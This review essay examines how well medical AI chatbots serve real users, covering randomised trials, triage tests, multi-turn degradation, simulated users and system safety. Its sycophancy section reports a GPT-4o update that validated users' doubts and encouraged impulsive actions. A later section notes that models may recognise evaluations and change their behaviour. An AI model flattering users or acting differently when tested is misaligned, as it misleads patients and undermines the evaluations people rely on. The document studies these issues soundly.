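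Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary group. The rate of false alarms was almost the same, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. In the mammography experiment, radiologists had usually followed the program's advice when it was wrong, but the researchers had made 30 percent of the later suggestions wrong. A good program gives bad advice much less often, so automation bias does less damage. In Sweden, a radiologist also read every mammogram, which kept the doctors in practice. The trial had no group in which the program worked alone, so it can't show how many of the program's mistakes the radiologists caught.

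## People who ask AI systems for advice

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually has no way to check the answer, whereas a radiologist can check a program's reading of a mammogram against the image. The person asking also has to decide which symptoms to mention without knowing which ones matter, then find the useful part of the reply and act on it. A patient can therefore do the wrong thing even when the chatbot has all the necessary medical knowledge.

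*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32 percent of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

### A trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, run from August to October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and each contained irrelevant details. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain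 each scenario.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most chose a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group. In each answer, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if any of them was on the doctors' list.

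When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right care in 56.3 percent. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right care in less than 44.2 percent. The control group did significantly better at naming conditions and about as well at choosing care. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the control group was correct more than 40 percent of the time when naming conditions. Participants in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the scenario required.

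Participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers searched the conversations to see which conditions the models had mentioned.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
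| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, and participants named one in their answers at most about half as often. So more was lost between the model and the participant's answer than between the scenario and the model. Participants would have named a relevant condition about 47 percent of the time if they had told the models everything but still dropped half of the right suggestions, compared with about 69 percent if they had told the models no more than they did but kept every right suggestion.

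Participants found it hard to choose between the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. The models' replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. *CARE-Bench* includes a reply to a dizzy user that put the most important part, a question about the symptoms, at the end.

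The scoring may exaggerate the loss. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, regardless of how many wrong ones it also included. This favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. A participant could also understand that a headache was an emergency without remembering the name of the condition. Neither objection applies to the choice of care, where the loss was smaller.

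The researchers also read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

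The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In another, the model recommended calling part of a US phone number as well as the Australian emergency number. Some participants noticed a mistake and redirected the conversation. One participant withheld a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestions. Another trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

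Two participants given the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised emergency care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. Science News points out that this advice could kill a real patient.

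Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between similar messages, but the word "suddenly" should make the advice more urgent, because a sudden, extremely severe headache is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o's mistake was to recommend rest without finding out how the other headache had started. Ordinary variation between runs may also explain part of the difference, since the researchers saw only one conversation with each participant.

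### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60 percent, the approximate pass mark. But in several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on the questions for a scenario while participants using it scored below 20 percent on the scenario itself. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' results, so they didn't show which scenarios would cause the most trouble.

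The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. They ran this ten times for each combination of model and scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and chose the right care 57.3 percent of the time, both well above the human results. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care.

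To see whether the simulation could at least identify the harder scenarios, the researchers fitted a straight line for each model:

human accuracy = a + b × simulated accuracy

If b is 1, a scenario that is 30 points easier for simulated patients is also 30 points easier for people. If b is 0, the simulated result does not help predict the human result.

| Model | b for choosing care | b for naming a condition |
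|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

These estimates are rough because there are only ten scenarios per model, and a moderate relationship is still possible for choosing care. But none of the six ranges comes close to 1.

### Real symptoms and newer models

The participants were acting, so they could have done either worse or better than real patients. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts and has more reason to get the answer right than a volunteer paid £2.25. But real patients may be frightened or in pain, and they don't have a written description of their symptoms. The scenarios covered common conditions, so results could differ for rare ones.

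Much stronger models have since replaced the three models in the trial. There seems to be no published repeat of the trial with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how much the gap has narrowed. More medical knowledge alone would probably not close it, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when given the scenario directly.

Newer models still make dangerous mistakes even when no user is involved. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about respiratory problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three models sometimes underestimated how urgently patients needed care and made major safety errors, especially in acute and high-risk cases.

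*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study with real symptoms, is more encouraging. It describes a research chatbot that Google offered to US users of its Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions. One behaved like an ordinary chatbot and left users to decide what to mention. The other four interviewed users before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these asked the standard questions doctors learn, such as when the problem started and what makes it worse, and the other two let the model choose its questions.

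A total of 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five. The versions that interviewed participants were on average 27.6 percent more accurate than the ordinary one. Versions that asked standard questions were right 77.5 percent of the time and versions that chose their own questions 72.1 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

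Doctors rely on interviewing patients too. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and asking about the patient's history matched the final diagnosis.

Interviewing users therefore seems to help the chatbot get the information it needs. Breda and colleagues did not measure whether users understood the list or acted on it, so their results should be compared with the 69 percent of conversations in which the 2024 models mentioned a relevant condition, and only roughly, because the cases and scoring differ. They attribute the Oxford participants' low score largely to users giving incomplete or inaccurate information, but more of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Some Fitbit users may also have known their diagnosis before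 the conversation, which would have helped them describe the right symptoms.

People seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 130 people to discuss their own health questions with two chatbots, without telling them which was which. One was an ordinary version of Gemini. The other asked for more context and showed its best answer so far in a separate column, so that its questions stood out. Participants rated the chatbot that asked questions as more helpful and better tailored to their concerns. The study did not measure the accuracy of the advice.

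### Information that arrives in pieces

A drawback of interviews is that models often become less accurate when they get information over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split each of 600 tasks from existing benchmarks into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In a maths problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs, the first message asked when he would be ready, and later ones gave his speed, his target and how fast the snowballs melted.

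Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance was 39 percent lower when the information arrived in pieces over several messages than when models got the original task in one message. When models got all the pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95.1 percent of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores on four of the six kinds of task.

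| Task | Original, in one message | Pieces, in one message | Pieces, over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| Searching a database | 93.0% | 86.5% | 46.0% |
| Giving commands to other software | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| Elementary maths | 91.7% | 89.7% | 70.7% |

The models often answered before they had all the information and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then relied too heavily on those answers, even when they were wrong. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. None of the tasks was medical, but *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports a similar problem in step-by-step triage. A chatbot that has already suggested heartburn may not change its advice enough when the patient mentions chest pain three messages later.

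Laban and Hayashi found that most of the loss in performance was in reliability. They ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). Scores in good runs fell by 16 percent on average, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Part of this result follows from how reliability is defined. If a task is scored right or wrong and a model goes from ten successes in ten runs to five, its 90th percentile is still 100 percent, so the entire loss counts as lost reliability. Setting the temperature to zero for both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points.

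Repeating the information improved GPT-4o's scores. On four kinds of task, it averaged 93.0 percent when it got all the information at once and 59.1 percent when it got it in pieces. The latter score rose to 65.3 percent when each new message repeated all the earlier pieces, and to 76.6 percent when a final message summarised everything. In an ordinary conversation, the software can't predict which message will be the last, but a medical chatbot could list all the symptoms and ask the patient to confirm them before it gives advice.

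Better training may help more. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) write in *Found in Conversation* that even leading models still have this problem. They trained small models to respond to information given in pieces as if it had all come in one message, and the models reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the problem arises because models misread what users want, not because they lack the ability to do the tasks. The results from training small models fit that explanation.

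Interviewing the user can help even if the model uses the extra information imperfectly. In the Fitbit study, the versions of the chatbot that interviewed users did better than the ordinary one, even though they received information in pieces.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. Developers train models using people's ratings of answers, which can encourage sycophancy because people often like to hear that they are right.

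In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. The update had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. The model had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process did not include a specific test for sycophancy.

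A patient who hopes nothing is wrong may play down a symptom, and a sycophantic chatbot may agree. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that, in one test of ChatGPT Health, advice in borderline cases became less urgent when friends or family made light of the symptoms. This may not be sycophancy, because a relative's opinion can contain information about how ill someone is.

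Long conversations give a chatbot more chances to go wrong, and each answer may also become more likely to be dangerous as the conversation continues. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. A test that uses only single messages can't detect this decline.

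### A tool for clinicians in Nairobi

Another approach is to give the advice to a health professional, who can judge it better than a patient can. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship treat most of the patients there. AI Consult used GPT-4o to look for mistakes as clinicians typed their notes, but the clinicians still made all the decisions. The tool showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for advice that the clinician could ignore, and a red pop-up for a safety problem that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

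In an earlier version of Penda's system, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. The new version ran automatically whenever a clinician finished an important part of the record. Penda had considered running it when patients left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda also reduced unnecessary red alerts and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

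The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had access rated the records of 5,666 visits. During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits.

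In the first month, by contrast, the effects on diagnosis and treatment were small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about the same rate as in the comparison group, whose clinicians couldn't see the alerts. Penda then coached clinicians, chose colleagues at each clinic to help them, and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent in the comparison group. The underlying model didn't change during this time, although Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts.

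OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it. The doctors rated written records, so some of the apparent improvement could reflect better notes instead of better care. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately about whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

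Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a follow-up trial of an almost identical tool at Penda. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Experts again judged that clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent of patients whose clinicians worked without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial therefore couldn't establish whether the tool improved patients' health. Detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospitalisation or death would probably take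 more than 100,000 patients.

The clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and considered about 92 percent of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The experts considered the clinician's decision to follow the advice or not unjustified in 71.6 percent of cases. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, which may have limited its effect. But about 4 percent of the advice was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so clinicians still needed to judge each alert.

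## Fixed test formats and simulated users in place of real people

Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well people would do with a medical chatbot. Researchers and companies still use both because these tests are fast and cheap and put nobody at risk. Trials with people are so slow that much stronger models had appeared by the time Bean and colleagues published their results.

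Whether a test can replace real users depends on its construct validity, which is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to language models and describes several aspects of it. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable measure, and content validity if its tasks cover everything important about the subject. It has criterion validity if its results match an independent measure, such as what happens to real patients. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), different tests of the same ability should also give similar results. So a chatbot's measured skill at judging urgency shouldn't depend much on whether it answers with a letter or a sentence.

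### The test of ChatGPT Health

Two days after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, researchers at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York began testing it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used 30 medical scenarios. They wrote two versions of each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. Three doctors decided how urgently each of the resulting 60 vignettes (short case descriptions) needed care:

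- A: home care, watching the symptoms
- B: a doctor's appointment in the coming weeks
- C: a doctor's appointment in the next day or two
- D: the emergency department, immediately

For half the vignettes, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The 16 variants of each vignette differed in the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient had a problem such as a lack of insurance. That gave 960 responses. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one letter without asking questions.

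The chatbot under-triaged 52 percent of the emergencies, advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended seeing a doctor in 65 percent of the cases that needed only home care. Ramaswamy and colleagues thought real users would probably get no better advice on emergencies, because they leave out symptoms.

The 52 percent figure comes from only four vignettes, two describing an asthma attack and two describing diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Each vignette had 16 variants, giving 64 responses in total. Of these, 33 were not urgent enough, including 28 for the asthma attack. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, such as a stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Pooling the two sets would give an under-triage rate of 17 percent (33 of 192). Neither figure is an estimate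 of how many real emergencies the chatbot would miss, because the cases were not a random sample of those that users bring to it.

A reviewer raised this problem before publication, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*, and asked whether the chatbot would answer differently if it could reply freely. The researchers replied that they had not tried other prompts and had chosen the letters to make scoring reproducible. The reviewer also said that the 960 responses were not really 960 tests, since most of the variations barely affected the advice.

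One of their findings doesn't depend on how anyone scores the advice. When a 27-year-old patient told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 variants, but it appeared in none when the message also included normal blood test results. Only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts triggered the banner. A fixed test was enough to find this fault quickly.

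OpenAI told Pulse, a British publication for health professionals, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. This objection concerns construct validity, and OpenAI is better placed than outsiders to support it with evidence. The journal's editors had asked Ramaswamy and colleagues for data on actual use, but the researchers had none.

### Answers in letters and answers in sentences

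Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. In their first study, they used their own asthma case to test five general-purpose models, 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 was right in only four of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could write freely. Of two Gemini models, one chose the correct letter six times and the other never did, but both were right in all 25 free-text answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

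The researchers ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, using the original wording and a version rewritten in a patient's style, each with both kinds of answer. In this test the letters made the models look safer, although the earlier result suggests that the letters had created the failure.

| Patient's message | Answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
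|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Much of the reversal comes from converting free-text advice into letters. For the ketoacidosis case without blood tests, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately and be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no level for same-day care. Two language models graded the answers and were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they often recorded this advice as C. When the six models had to pick a letter for the same message, they chose D in all 12 runs. On the four emergency vignettes, every free-text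 answer that was counted as under-triage advised same-day care.

The two studies also used different cases. In the first study's broader comparison, which covered 17 scenarios, the researchers removed the letters and the developer's instructions to the model at the same time. Free text was 6.4 percentage points ahead in that comparison and 3.1 points behind in the second study.

Both formats affect the result. A model that must answer with a letter has to make a final decision, even if it might otherwise have asked for more information. A free-text answer can include questions and conditions, but someone then has to decide which letter it corresponds to. In about 60 percent of the free-text answers, the advice on going to hospital depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37 percent included a direct question. In both formats, the test ended before the patient could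 reply.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that a rate that changes this much with the format is a property of the measurement. The models wrote a new answer in each format, so some of the difference may be a real change in their advice, as the researchers acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. A doctor judged 20 of 23 sampled answers safe and disagreed with the emergency label for the asthma case, but this was one doctor's view of a small sample, and the three doctors in the original study had agreed closely with one another.

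Conditional advice is also safe only if patients follow the conditions. Someone without a glucose meter might remember "be seen today" but still accept a clinic appointment for the next morning when they phone. In Bean and colleagues' trial, participants' answers omitted about half of the relevant medical conditions that chatbots had mentioned. Scoring the text differently can't show what patients would do with it.

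The replication also doesn't show whether ChatGPT Health triages safely, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not access it in Australia. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their basic variant, which is too little evidence to tell whether it is better or worse than the six models. The product has probably changed since then. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that the free version's new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performs about as well as OpenAI's best models on the company's own health tests. There seems to be no published repeat of the January test on ChatGPT Health itself.

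Under-triage also appears in other tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that GPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. So the format can't explain all such failures, though the 52 percent is a poor estimate of how often they happen.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

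Unlike a vignette, a simulated user can answer a chatbot's questions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of simulated users with people so far. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. A customer-service agent built on GPT-5.2 served them, then handled the same tasks for 31 simulated users. None of the tasks was safety-critical, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply to medicine.

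They combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour, and each of these averages several features. If people show a feature at a rate h and the simulator shows it at a rate m, the score for that feature is

100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h)

For example, 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of messages from a simulator based on GPT-4o. This gives a score of 100 × 2 × 1 / 30, or about 7. The other two comparisons cover the users' ratings of the conversation and how often the agent succeeded on tasks of different difficulty. The table shows the best simulator, which used DeepSeek-V3.1. People score below 100 because the researchers compared separate groups of people with one another.

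| Comparison | People | Best simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Style, such as length and politeness | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Amount of information given | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Expressing doubt and asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings of the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Index (average) | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The simulated customers were generally too cooperative. They tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at once, whereas a person might write only that they needed help with a return. They were also more polite and less likely to accuse the agent. When something went wrong, they often quietly tried another approach. The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators.

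The index can exaggerate or hide the differences that matter for a particular purpose. Nearly half of the best simulator's shortfall comes from style, which may have little effect on whether the agent succeeds. The GPT-4o simulator scored 31.5 on style but 90.4 on success rates, close to the 91.9 for people. For a medical chatbot, how much users reveal probably matters far more than how polite they are. The human baseline is also imperfect, because the participants played a part from written instructions.

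*Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used similar retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulators overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. They were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the disparities grew with age. A single correction for all users could therefore make the estimates worse for some of them.

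A simulator may also use knowledge that real users lack. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real conversations in which a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compared the user's next message with a simulated one. Real users objected after 20.5 percent of challenges and 8.2 percent of endorsements. A GPT-based simulator objected after 27.1 percent of each, because its objections depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot had endorsed a belief that was judged to be wrong, the simulator objected 58 percent of the time and real users 12 percent.

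That difference could hide a dangerous failure. Suppose a patient wrongly believes that his chest pain is heartburn, and a sycophantic chatbot agrees. A simulated patient like Huang's would often correct the mistake, and the conversation would end well, whereas a real patient would usually accept the answer. Huang's conversations were mostly not about health, and language models judged who was right, so the exact figures may not carry over. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude responded to being challenged more like people do, so researchers need to check each simulator separately.

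### Models that recognise a test

People behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that some language models can often tell when they are being evaluated and may change their behaviour too.

A message that lists four lettered options and asks for a confidence score looks much more like an exam than a worried patient's question does. Simulated users may also be recognisable because their messages are unusually tidy and polite. A model that recognised a test could be more careful than usual, which would make it look safer than it is, or it could treat the case as an academic exercise. There is no evidence that either happened in the ChatGPT Health study. But the possibility weakens any claim that a model will respond to patients as it does to test cases, and running more of the same tests wouldn't rule it out.

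### The argument for real users

These findings support an argument that only tests with real users can reveal some failures. Its premise is that certain dangerous failures depend on what users leave out, how they interpret the reply and what they do next. A fixed test can't reveal these failures because it replaces the user with a script. A simulated user can reveal them only if it behaves as people do in these respects, and researchers can check that only by comparing it with real people.

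Bean and colleagues' trial strongly supports the premise. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* makes a similar case about mental health, where danger can build gradually as the chatbot and the user influence each other.

Scripted tests can, however, catch a chatbot that ignores new information. *CARE-Bench* reveals a patient's symptoms in stages and checks whether the chatbot changes its advice when it should. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that a chatbot can ask its questions before anyone scores it. Neither approach can show whether real patients would have mentioned the same information, or what they would do with the advice.

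The claim about simulators is also too strong. Even a crude simulated user can reveal a fault, just as a crude driving simulator can. *VeriSim* (2026) made simulated patients communicate less clearly, and the accuracy of one medical model, Meditron-70B, fell from 78.4 to 62.8 percent. The model's developers now know about a weakness, whether or not real patients are unclear in the same way. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots for low- and middle-income countries with more than 5,000 simulated messages in several languages. Recruiting people for every such test would be slow and expensive.

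Simulators still need to be compared with people. VeriSim's human reviewers rated its conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism on average, but that is mainly evidence of face validity. A conversation can look real even if real patients would typically leave out different symptoms. The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that developers can find many interactive failures without real users but can't tell how common these failures are or show that few remain.

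### Simulators trained on real conversations

Most of these simulators are general-purpose models instructed to act like a user, and training them on real conversations could make them more realistic. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant on conversations with different simulators, then asked 283 people to compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing model beat the original assistant 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator that was itself trained on real users' messages won 58 percent of the time.

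That is a real improvement, but the study covered everyday requests, not safety, and the researchers needed people to show it. A simulator that is realistic in one setting may also be less so in another. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real conversations about coding and writing. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate users, was among the closest to real users on coding. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, the same simulator scored only 46.9 on their index.

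Mehri and colleagues also found that combining simulators with different habits matched the variety of real users more closely than using either alone. But on coding, the best simulators still differed from real users by about 0.25 on a scale where 0 means identical, while two samples of real users differed from each other by 0.03.

In medicine, privacy rules often make real patients' conversations hard to obtain, so *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) used conversations with actors as its standard for simulated patients. Actors who train medical students may be clearer and more consistent than people who are ill. A hospital or chatbot company could train a simulator on its own records with patients' consent, but it would still need to check the simulator on patients whose conversations were not used in training.

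### Exposing people to untested systems

It also seems wrong to test a chatbot on real patients when it might tell someone having a heart attack to stay at home. *PatientHub* (2026) gives avoiding such risks as one reason to use simulated patients, and Suh and colleagues make the same point about models still in training.

The objection is strong against giving sick people an untested chatbot, but much weaker against trials like Bean and colleagues', in which healthy volunteers worked from written scenarios and came to no harm if they chose the wrong care. Skipping such trials still puts patients at risk, because members of the public become the first real users, usually with nobody checking what happens to them.

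Developers can test in stages. They can start with vignettes and simulated users, which will expose many faults, and fix those before anyone depends on the system. Tests with volunteers and written scenarios can then show whether people give the chatbot the information it needs and understand its replies. After that, patients can use it while a clinician reviews the advice before they act on it. Only then would the company release it to a limited group. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar combination of simulated and human testing for customer service. Researchers use simulators to compare many agents, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the agents still rank in the same order.

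Staged trials can't rule out rare disasters, because the 3/p rule applies to people as well. A trial of 600 volunteers with no dangerous outcomes would show only that the rate is below about one in 200. Systems already in service have many more users. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed sessions with Symptomate, a public website that advises people how urgently to seek care. If researchers followed up that many independent users and found no deaths caused by bad advice, they could put the rate of such deaths below about one in 39,000. But the site recorded only what users said they intended to do, not whether they went to a doctor or what happened to them. To learn that, a company would have to ask some of its users to take part in a follow-up, including those who closed the page before the end.

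## Whether failures belong to the component or the whole system

When a patient doesn't mention chest pain and a chatbot suggests an antacid, it is hard to say which of them failed. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, thinks that looking for the part that failed often misleads investigators. In her view, safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who use it and the organisations that run it, so engineers can't establish it by inspecting the parts one at a time.

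### Leveson's argument and the reply to it

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI. Its first lesson is that reliable parts are neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Suppose a hospital's sepsis program must send an alert whenever a patient's risk passes a threshold, and its paging software must silence repeat alerts for an hour to avoid overwhelming nurses. If a patient triggers a false alarm at noon and becomes seriously ill at 12:20, the paging software silences the second alert and no nurse comes, even though both programs meet their requirements. Conversely, a car with fairly poor vision software can be safe if it slows down whenever the software's confidence is low.

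Whether someone gets hurt depends on the state of the whole system and its surroundings. Engineers write each part's requirements on assumptions about what the other parts and the people will do, and those assumptions can be false even when every part meets its requirements. Few engineers would dispute this. The argument also assumes, more debatably, that such failures are common enough for engineers to organise their work around them instead of concentrating on better parts.

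One of Dobbe's examples is a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway. The driver had kept his hands off the wheel despite repeated warnings. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the truck's white side against a bright sky, which sounds like two separate lapses. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the software to identify a crossing truck, and that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. So the software worked as designed, but the car was safe only with an attentive driver.

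The opposing view is that most of these failures come from a faulty component or a missing requirement. In the hospital example, the missing requirement is that the paging software must never silence an alert for a patient who has got worse. Once somebody writes that down, silencing such an alert is an ordinary software fault that a programmer can fix. Blaming "the system" can also leave nobody responsible for fixing anything.

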